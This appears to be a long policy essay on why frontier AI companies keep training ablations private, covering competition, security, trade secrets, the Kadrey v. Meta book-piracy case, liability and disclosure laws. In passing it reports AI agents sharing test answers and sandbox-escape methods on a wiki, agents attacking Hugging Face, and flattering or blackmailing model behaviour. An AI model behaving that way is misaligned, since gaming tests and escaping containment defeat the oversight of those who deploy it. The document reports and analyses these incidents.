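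By this measure, commercial interest justifies delaying publication of a typical ablation by some months, but gives little reason to withhold it permanently. But the formula measures the value of only one result at a time. Because average progress is largely made up of such results, a company that published all of them promptly could lose most of its lead, even though each was worth only a few weeks of lead.

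Rivals may also gain less from a published ablation because the effect of one training choice can depend on the others. The numerical precision fix that Khatri and colleagues studied greatly improved their baseline but made little difference to their final recipe at 8 billion parameters. A rival that adopted the fix because of the first result might have gained nothing.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

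In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, the 2017 Google work that introduced the design behind today's language models.

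By the same calculation, the field's compute requirements fall by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. Nearly any single ablation would lose its commercial value in that time, so a six-month embargo is a fairly reasonable compromise between competition and science.

According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's own models did worse. This is more troubling than an embargo that delays every result equally, because choosing what to publish based on the results makes a company's methods look more reliable than they are, however careful each published paper is. The researchers also said DeepMind held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Simple competition doesn't explain this, since publishing that work would have hurt a rival.

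These accounts come from unnamed staff, as reported by a newspaper. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research, according to Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Its record since then is mixed. In June 2026 the company published its unflattering experiments on Gemini's bad habits, but without exact scores.

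### The security argument

Published methods can also make dangerous AI abilities available to more people. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes compute $C^*$ with today's methods. If a company publishes an improvement with efficiency gain $g$, the requirement falls to $C^*/g$, so anyone with compute between $C^*/g$ and $C^*$ can now train such a model. Some of them may have no safeguards and not want any.

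The compute requirement falls quickly in any case. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At the lower rate, if a model took $10^{26}$ operations to train, a developer could match it a year later with about $6 \times 10^{24}$, little more than twice the compute of one of Microsoft AI's mixture experiments. The estimate counts every way of catching up, including training on a stronger model's outputs, so the share due to published research is unknown.

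Some proposals for controlling AI treat publishing methods as safe. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public because inspectors would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. The day after Kaplan's figures came out, a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), argued that they undermine this reasoning, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Another commenter replied that Kaplan had described most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the strongest might have used more compute. That is a fair point, but if the compute needed falls sixfold each year, smaller clusters would soon be enough for those models too.

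The argument is serious for capability ablations but applies to very few safety ablations. Nobody can use Anthropic's results on ethical advice, for example, to build a more dangerous model.

Some ablations are risky to publish in full. An experiment that identifies which examples teach a model to refuse also shows a person with open weights what to train against. A full account of an experiment that filters dangerous biology out of pretraining data would list the texts that matter for that knowledge. Publishing test scenarios can spoil the tests, because later models may be pretrained on descriptions of them. In each case, a company could publish the size of the effect and keep the examples private.

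A safety method might also improve capability. The model that OpenAI rewarded for good traits also did better at software engineering, and if that gain is real, the method has some commercial and military value. But much of what the published safety studies leave out could not help anyone build anything. Examples include repeated runs with new seeds and the refusal rate before and after Anthropic rebalanced its safety data. Security is a poor explanation for these omissions, and cost, commercial caution and legal caution are all better ones.

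### Trade secrets

In the United States, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means, such as taking apart a product they bought. Most state laws are similar. Publishing the information permanently ends the protection, even if the company later withdraws the paper.

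Failed experiments can also qualify as trade secrets. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. An ablation that shows that a promising dataset is useless fits that description closely.

This matters most when staff change employers. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki Data figures reported by Nolan. California voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so companies there rely heavily on trade-secret law. That law works better against an engineer who takes files than against one who remembers that an idea failed. A former employer would find it very hard to prove that a rival's team skipped an experiment because of what a new colleague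 knew.

Trade secret law gives companies a reason to be careful about what they publish, but not to withhold everything, because a company loses protection only for what it discloses. Microsoft AI, for example, described the effect of two bad data sources without naming them, which kept their identity secret. A company can also show full results to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement without losing its protection or any right to redact those results from documents that a disclosure law requires.

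The claim that trade-secret law keeps ablations private is an inference from these incentives, since the companies' public explanations refer to competition in general. OpenAI gave a similar reason for omitting a compute figure from its post-mortem on exposed reasoning, saying the number was commercially sensitive.

### Meta's experiments with pirated books

Kadrey v. Meta revealed, in unusual detail, ablations that Meta had not meant to publish. Thirteen authors, mostly well-known fiction writers, sued Meta for downloading their books from LibGen and other online collections of pirated texts and using them to train its Llama models.

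Business Insider's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025) describes an internal document from the court record. Meta replaced part of Llama's training data with books from LibGen and retrained the model. In one version the books covered science, technology and fiction, and in another they were all fiction. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose by 4.5% with the mixed books and by 6% with fiction alone. On SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, the score rose by up to 5.5%.

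According to the article, a 5% gain on BoolQ means almost 800 more correct answers, a figure based on all 15,942 questions in the dataset. Developers normally test on the validation set of 3,270 questions, where five percentage points would be about 160 answers. At an accuracy near 75%, the standard error of the difference between two models on that set is about 1.1 points, so the advantage of fiction alone over the mixed books could easily be chance. The gain over the original data is more convincing, especially because it appeared with both sets of books, although the article does not include the number of times Meta trained each version.

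An outside researcher told Business Insider that a model could answer one BoolQ question, about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*, only if its training data included Tolkien's books. BoolQ normally supplies a passage that contains the answer, so the improvement probably came more from better reading comprehension than from knowledge of particular novels. Meta also replaced other text with the books, so the result measures their value relative to the text they replaced.

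In autumn 2022, Meta downloaded more than two million books from LibGen to test whether books were worth paying for. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by authors suing Meta, quotes the company's internal messages at length. One message explained that the team would measure performance at different amounts of data and use that to "decide which licenses to buy for the actual model". An internal note on the first results called the benefit "negligible" and the legal limitations significant, and Meta did not train a Llama model on that copy.

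A few months later Meta changed its mind, downloaded LibGen again and compared its contents with a publisher's catalogue. An engineer testified that 90% of the catalogue was already in LibGen, so Meta did not need to make the purchase. According to the paper, tests on pirated collections ran almost continuously from March 2024 to February 2025.

A data ablation can be turned into a price, which explains why both a buyer and a seller would want to see it. If a dataset brings an efficiency gain of $g$ and a training run costs $K$, then matching the result without the dataset would cost $gK$. The dataset saves

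$$(g-1)K$$

per run. With a gain of 1.1 and a run that costs $100 million, a company should be willing to pay up to $10 million to use the data once. A publisher who knew $g$ could ask for most of that.

Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, suggests in *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* that companies keep ablations private partly for this reason, and partly because the numbers could weaken their position in copyright suits. This is his inference as an outsider. The closest documentary support is an internal message, quoted in the authors' filing, warning that if Meta licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". The message shows that someone at Meta considered how licensing would look in court, but it does not mention publishing experiments.

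### What the ablations could prove in court

Meta's defence, fair use, allows some copying without permission. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A large measured benefit from books would have helped the authors argue that Meta had taken something valuable, but it would also have helped Meta argue that it needed to copy so much.

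The authors suing Meta argued that the pirated books had made Llama only marginally better than some competitors, and pointed out that Meta had built other models without LibGen. They also complained that Meta had offered no evidence that whole books worked better than shorter portions. An ablation comparing the two would have provided that evidence, so secrecy is not always in a defendant's interest. In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta argued that no market for licensing the authors' books as training data existed or was likely to form.

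In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the claim about training. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) accepts that books make especially valuable training data and notes that Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But it holds that the plaintiffs had no right to the market for licensing their works as training data. The value of books as training data, which Meta's ablations had measured, was therefore close to undisputed and did not decide the case.

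The order gives less weight than the plaintiffs had hoped to two accounts of why Meta gave up on licensing books. The US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), repeats the court's explanation that licensing proved harder than Meta had expected. The plaintiffs said Meta gave up because free copies were available. Both explanations could be true, and neither depends on how much the books improved Llama.

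Chhabria thought the authors might have won with a different argument, that models trained on books will flood the market with competing ones, but they had presented no evidence for it. An ablation could supply some, though it would need a different outcome measure from Meta's. A developer would train one model with romance novels and one without, ask both to write romances, and measure how many readers would accept each model's work in place of a human author's. If the model trained without the novels did nearly as well, copying them would have added little to the competition. The ruling binds only the thirteen authors, and the judge wrote that it does not make Meta's use of copyrighted books lawful in general, so companies still have reason to consider how such an experiment would look in a later lawsuit.

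Ablations could matter again when a court sets damages. A copyright owner in the United States can claim the infringer's profits attributable to the infringement, and the infringer then has to show which profits came from other sources. An ablation showing that the work had little effect would help the company do that. The owner can instead choose statutory damages, a sum for each work within limits set by law, which don't require measuring what the work contributed.

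Dividing the benefit between owners is harder still. Write $v(S)$ for a model's score after training on a set of books $S$. Removing any one book $i$ will usually change almost nothing, so

$$v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\}) \approx 0$$

for every book, even if removing all of them costs five points. The other books teach much the same things, as Gemini's remaining answers did in the experiment on date confusion. Sharing five points equally among two million books gives each 0.0000025 of a point. No experiment could detect that, and an author and a company could both cite accurate ablations in support of very different payments.

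### Safer designs and product liability

The authors' lawyers obtained Meta's results through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, so an unpublished ablation can still end up in court. But withholding an ablation can keep a case from reaching discovery, because a plaintiff in an American federal court must first state a plausible claim, and a published experiment may supply the necessary facts.

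Such facts could be especially useful to someone who says that a product's design injured them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and the product was not reasonably safe without it. California's courts also use a test from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), which requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury. Juries consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product less useful.

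An ablation answers several of these questions at once. The model trained without the suspect component is the alternative design. Its existence proves that the company could build it, and tests of both models measure the difference in risk and usefulness. If the component raises the probability of harm per conversation from $p_1$ to $p_0$, the average harm is $L$, and removing the component costs $B$ per conversation, then a simple version of the comparison favours removal when

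$$(p_0 - p_1)L > B$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removal cuts serious harms from three to one per hundred million conversations, and that each harm costs the victim $500,000. The safer design saves victims an average of one cent per conversation, so it is worth adopting if it costs the company and its users less than that.

Anthropic has published a comparison of Mythos 5 with a version trained to respect boundaries, and admitted that leaving out that training was a mistake. A lawyer for someone harmed by the model could use that admission against the company. The company's lawyers could reply that the measured difference was small enough to be due to chance, and that the released version was more useful. Anthropic's decision to publish is some evidence that fear of liability does not always keep companies from releasing such comparisons.

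In a lawsuit, an ablation run before release could show that the company knew of a safer alternative. One run after an accident may still show that a safer alternative was possible, though not that the company knew of it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, so that companies are not punished for fixing things. Several federal courts have held that the rule does not cover tests and investigations that follow an accident. A company that repairs its training mix may therefore be better protected than one that first runs an ablation to find the cause.

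The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas the app expressed.

OpenAI faces several large lawsuits from governments. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages.

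Unlike a claim of defective design, a claim that a company misrepresented a product's safety depends mainly on whether its statements were misleading, and plaintiffs do not have to prove that a better model was available. An ablation could still be evidence of what OpenAI knew when it made those statements. If the company had tested its thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o, a finding that the reward increased flattery would probably help the states, while a finding of no effect would probably help OpenAI, which has published neither result.

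California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Records of earlier incidents could show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. An experiment in which a different reward made agents less likely to break out would bear on whether a better safeguard was available. It is not known whether ablations will play a part in any of these cases.

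Liability may do the most harm by discouraging companies from running experiments at all. Discovery in a lawsuit can reach unpublished results, so the only sure way to avoid having an awkward result on record is not to run the ablation. Skipping it is also risky, because a jury may think that a careful company would have tested. No public document shows an AI company declining a safety experiment for this reason, but the incentive is real, and outsiders would have great difficulty detecting such a decision.

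### Reasons to publish

But companies also gain from openness, because researchers like to publish and can choose their employer. By Zeki Data's count, Google DeepMind's share of hires for research and advanced engineering jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23. Three years later it was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

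The same data are good reason to doubt that secrecy was the main cause. Anthropic says very little about how it trains its production models, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Current and former DeepMind staff mentioned pay, morale and the chance of owning shares in a rival before it goes public. Freedom to publish probably matters to some researchers, but evidently most of them care more about those other attractions.

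Regulators and politicians also reward disclosure, but they tend to ask for safety reports rather than experiments. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a complaint that the company was late with its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A longer report appeared in late June. Safety researchers similarly criticized Meta for a brief document on Llama 4, while OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. A company can satisfy this pressure by publishing a safety report on time, even if the report contains no ablations.

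Companies have given a few reasons for openness. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company is publishing its figures on AI-led research, oversight of agents and compute use so that the public and governments have better visibility. Pachocki wanted common safety measures across the industry. Kaplan says that companies rarely share data of this kind, and that he published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. That exchange suggests one company's disclosure can make it easier for another to follow, perhaps because neither then gives up an advantage alone. So far these disclosures have been measurements of progress, which are much less useful to a competitor than the experiments behind them.

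Rivals' interests overlap more on safety ablations than on capability ablations. A company that publishes a way to train stronger models loses customers if a competitor learns the method. It loses little if a competitor learns from it how to stop agents from blackmailing people, and it may benefit, because a scandal at one company can bring lawsuits and restrictions for all of them. This would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed safety experiments on test models but say almost nothing about what made their products more capable.

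Publication also lets outsiders check a company's results at no cost to the company. Others have tried to replicate Anthropic's work on inoculation prompting, for example, and one replication found no benefit. A company that relies on the method in production would want to know that, and would have been much less likely to find out if it hadn't published the original experiment.

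## Rules and proposals for disclosing ablations

None of the main laws on frontier AI in Europe or the United States requires a company to run or publish an ablation. The European Union comes closest by requiring developers to document the reasons for their main training choices, but the document goes to regulators and can leave out the experiments behind those reasons.

| Rule | What developers must disclose about training choices | Who receives it |
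|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Key design choices and the reasons for them | EU and national regulators, on request |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Training method and data in outline, and how they differ from the developer's other models | The EU's AI Office, by the time of release |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing specific | The public, for reports on risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nothing specific so far | The public, for reports on risk |
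| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Federal agencies, which may test the finished model if the developer agrees |

### Explaining a choice and reporting an experiment

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", the methods of selecting data, and the computing power used. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe how they adapted the model, including alignment and fine-tuning.

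The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* presents the list as boxes to fill in. In the "Decision rationale" box, developers explain how and why they made their key training choices, in a recommended 200 words. They must report their compute and energy use to regulators to two significant figures, but they don't have to include any numbers in this box.

A developer could therefore comply without mentioning an experiment. Anthropic, for example, could write that it left certain alignment tasks out of Mythos 5's training because they made little measurable difference and staff found the model more usable without them. That would explain the choice, but to judge whether it was sound, a regulator would also need to know both versions' scores, how much scores usually vary between runs, and that Anthropic trained each version only once. The written reason is still useful, because a company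 that later gives a different one will have to explain the change.

Regulators see the form only if the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, requests it. The office must state the purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Companies that build products on the model receive parts of the form, but not the boxes on training design. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that public release is recommended but not required, and that the Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

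The European Commission (2025) also published a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report that includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, with a comparison of scores across versions of the model. This could cover existing ablations. If a company tested two versions of a model for dangerous behaviour and released the worse one, there is a good argument that both sets of results belong in the report. A company that never trained the second version would have no such comparison to report.

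The Code does require signatories to make one comparison, between the risks with their safeguards in place and the risks when testers have brought out the model's full abilities. This is at most an ablation of all the safeguards together, and many of them may be filters added after training.

The Code's rules on serious incidents go further into causes, requiring a signatory to give the AI Office a root cause analysis that covers the factors contributing to the model's harmful outputs. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident, which is enough time to repeat some post-training runs. The Code does not require any such runs, however, and a company could reasonably offer evidence from user traffic and reward scores instead, as OpenAI did for the goblins.

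The Code also has a demanding definition of a valid model evaluation, which mentions statistical power, confounding variables and repeated testing under different conditions. Extending it to comparisons between training runs would take little more than a requirement to repeat each run with different random seeds.

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The developer must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, and these summaries would include an ablation only if the company had relied on it. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than this threshold. The reporting requirement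 does not cover those models unless his figures leave out compute that the law counts. The EU presumes systemic risk from $10^{25}$ operations, so its rules cover many more models.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might well break the law if it credited a training change with reducing such a risk while holding an unpublished ablation that found no effect. The rule could encourage companies to stay silent as well as to be accurate, because a company that makes no claim about its training can't violate it in this way.

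New York's RAISE Act is very similar (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. In both states, a report on a critical safety incident needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Neither state requires an analysis of the cause.

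A new office in New York's financial regulator will implement the state's law, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples include information gathered after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore propose a rule on training experiments such as ablations without waiting for the legislature.

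California and New York both dropped compulsory audits from their AI safety bills. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves an earlier draft of the California bill that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports a similar cut in New York. California's auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol, so they would have had reason to examine a training experiment such as an ablation only if the protocol promised one.

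The federal approach relies on testing. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, thinks the assessments may build on existing voluntary tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. Testers can measure what a finished model does, but they would need checkpoints or retrained versions to find out why.

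### What companies may remove

California and New York let a company redact its published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, so readers can see that something is missing. It must also keep the full text for five years. These rules cover only information that would otherwise have been in the report. Neither law requires companies to report ablations, so a company can leave them out without saying so.

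The EU's Code of Practice gives the regulator more information than the public. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws require them. Signatories publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code does not require them to mark what they removed. Officials who receive the documentation form must follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets.

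### Voluntary arrangements

Companies have also made their own commitments, some under pressure. In September 2026 outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki, where they shared answers to test questions and ways to escape their sandbox. OpenAI had known but not told the public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, and that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment found during training, evaluation and deployment.

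OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. The framework is for tracking, investigating and disclosing instances of misalignment, and it came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. The framework should give outsiders more faults to ask about, and some investigations may include training experiments, but committing to disclose an instance does not commit OpenAI to retraining a model to find its cause.

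In May, OpenAI had already published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists evaluations, outside research, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents among the sources of evidence for its risk assessments, but it does not list comparisons of training recipes.

Outside evaluators working within the companies could learn much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope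 and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Neither arrangement commits a developer to publish ablations or run new ones. Still, access like an employee's should let METR find experiments that Anthropic ran and never mentioned. No law gives anyone outside a regulator that ability. An agreed scope may or may not extend that far. Goodfire would be a natural choice for such work at OpenAI because it has already traced a fault in Olmo to particular training pairs.

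### Registering experiments in advance

Few proposals for more openness about AI mention ablations, so most of the available precedents come from other fields. The best developed is clinical trial registration. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered at the start, and a 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion.

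Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, around when registration began, found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Standard treatments also improved over those years, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, so registration probably explains only part of the fall.

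Compliance has been poor. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% in total. Commercial sponsors did considerably better than universities and hospitals, which is mildly encouraging for a scheme aimed at companies. The regulator could impose fines but had not done so.

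Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues organised a workshop at NeurIPS 2020 where reviewers judged plans for experiments before there were any results. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed questions for natural language processing researchers to answer before starting a study. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called for a national registry of large AI models, which would list models, not experiments. No one appears to have proposed a public register of frontier companies' training experiments.

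A short entry in such a register could list the component under test, the starting checkpoint, the planned number of runs, the outcome measure and the smallest effect that would matter. Readers would then know whether a reported result was the best of fifty attempts and could correct for that.

Registering every experiment would be impractical, since Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models to choose one data mixture. A threshold of 1% of the final run's compute would limit the number of entries. If a company's experiments use $X$ times the compute of its final run in total, at most $100X$ of them can reach that threshold. For $X = 1$, that is at most 100 entries, or about five weeks of one person's time at two hours each. Many safety experiments would fall below the threshold, so the register could also accept voluntary entries for smaller ones, and readers could treat unregistered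 results as exploratory.

Companies would object that rivals could learn from their plans what they are working on. To avoid this, a company could register only a hash of each plan, a short code calculated from the document that reveals nothing about it but changes if anyone edits the text. The company would then publish the plan along with the results. If it registered twelve plans and published only one, everyone would know that eleven were missing.

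A registrar can confirm dates but cannot detect a run that the company never registered. Someone with access to the company's computing logs could. If 5% of the eligible runs were missing from the register, checking a random 60 from the logs against it would find at least one missing run about 95% of the time. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to do this in an afternoon, if their access extends to the logs.

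### Filing results in confidence

A company that will not publish an ablation may still be willing to show it to a regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society, with the details varying by recipient. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need the findings of internal evaluations and information about training methods and data. Neither proposal is specifically about ablations, but both could easily include them.

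The company would file the scores of every run in any comparison that influenced a safety decision, including runs that showed no effect. This would cost the company little, because it has already run the experiments. The regulator would spend more, because it needs staff who can tell a fair comparison from a confounded one. In Europe, the AI Office is the obvious recipient because it already receives unredacted Model Reports.

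The public learns nothing from secret filings, and the regulator may not notice what they contain. Drug regulation offers evidence for and against such filings. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the US regulator's reviews of the same trials. Going by the articles, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator had judged 51% of them positive.

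Doctors had therefore relied on a distorted record for years while an agency held a better one. But Turner and colleagues could correct it only because the companies had to file everything. A filing rule for AI would work best if it set a date for releasing the filings, or at least required the regulator to say publicly when a company's published claims do not match its filings.

### Publishing after a delay

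Other disclosure rules already allow delays. US patent applications normally become public after 18 months, and a drug company can postpone reporting its trial results while it seeks a product's first approval. No proposal seems to require AI companies to publish ablations after a fixed period. Plan A would make algorithmic progress public, but as part of a much larger scheme for inspecting computing clusters.

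By Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold yearly fall in compute requirements, 18 months of average progress is worth a factor of

$$6^{1.5} \approx 14.7$$

Almost no single ablation saves that much compute, so an 18-month delay would protect nearly all of its commercial value. The main burden on a company would be preparing old results for readers. California and New York could amend their existing laws so that trade-secret redactions expire after a set time, since companies must already keep the full text for five years. The state office would then only have to compare the redacted and full versions.

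For safety results, 18 months is a very long delay. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o's flattering update within days, and a company may replace a model several times before an ablation of it is published. It would be sensible to set different deadlines for different kinds of ablation. Those of data mixtures and architectures could wait, while an ablation about a fault in a model still in use could be due within a month or two of being finished. Companies would sometimes dispute which deadline applies. For example, results on the reward that made OpenAI's test model both better behaved and better at programming would be hard to classify.

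### Legal protection for disclosures

If fear of lawsuits discourages companies from running or publishing ablations, a law could protect them from liability for doing so. The closest bill is Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, which would protect AI developers from some civil claims over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers if the developers publish a model card and a specification of how the model should behave. Both documents are about the finished product, and the bill does not mention ablations. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes protection for outside researchers who test models, not for companies that disclose their own results.

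A narrower rule could bar anyone from using a published safety ablation in court as proof that the earlier product was defective. The company would have to publish both arms of the comparison, with the number of runs, within a fixed time. The rule would be inexpensive to administer because judges would apply it when a case arose. The main drawback is that injured people might lose the best evidence that a safer design was possible.

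That objection is serious, and medicine has dealt with it by separating analysis from facts. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes the analyses of errors that hospitals send to approved safety organisations privileged, but leaves the patient's original records available to the courts. A similar law could protect the ablation an AI company ran after an accident, but not the training logs, earlier test results and internal messages showing what the company knew beforehand. A plaintiff could still pay an expert to design a new comparison, though running it would require the company's data and a great deal of compute.

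Protection should also exclude experiments the company finished before release. Otherwise a company could learn that its model was dangerous and gain a defence by publishing that fact in an appendix.

### Credit in transparency indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index could give companies a point for publishing ablations, though nobody appears to have proposed this. To earn the point, a company might have to publish at least one controlled comparison of a safety-relevant training choice, along with both models' scores, the number of runs and the number of related comparisons it left out. The index team would check this indicator as it does the other 100, and each company would spend a few extra hours on it.

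Evidence on small rewards of this kind is mixed. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell and colleagues, 2016) found that the share of articles in *Psychological Science* reporting open data rose from under 3% to 39% after the journal began awarding badges for it. The journal had volunteered, and its editors were also promoting openness in other ways. When Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) offered randomly chosen authors at *BMJ Open* a badge for sharing data, the offer made no noticeable difference.

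A company could also earn the point by publishing an unimportant ablation. Graded scoring would make this harder if most of the credit went to tests close to the production model and to results that reflect badly on the company's own choices. But large developers already accept low scores on the index, so one more point is unlikely to persuade them to disclose more.

### Public money for replication

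Governments could pay outsiders to repeat frontier companies' ablations. SB 53 calls for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster whose purposes include safe and ethical AI, but only if the legislature funds the work. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to fully open models at Ai2. Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo, has campaigned for more such funding through his ATOM Project. These efforts support models and computing in general, and a fund reserved for replicating ablations seems to be a new idea.

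Replications of post-training need not be very expensive. About nine days of Olmo 3's training went on that stage, which at full use of its cluster comes to

$$9 \times 24 \times 1{,}024 \times \$2 \approx \$440{,}000$$

A comparison of two recipes, with three seeds each, would cost about $2.7 million, so $10 million a year would pay for three or four. The teams would publish their data and code, and anyone with the money to repeat a comparison could check the results.

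The usual objection is that Olmo is not Claude or GPT, so a replication may fail because the model is smaller rather than because the company's claim is wrong. This matters less when the company claims a general method, such as inoculation prompting, than when it explains a fault in one product. For product faults, the fund could instead pay an embedded evaluator to choose an experiment and pay the company to run it from its own checkpoint. The company would keep its weights and data.

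### The accidental grading under two schemes

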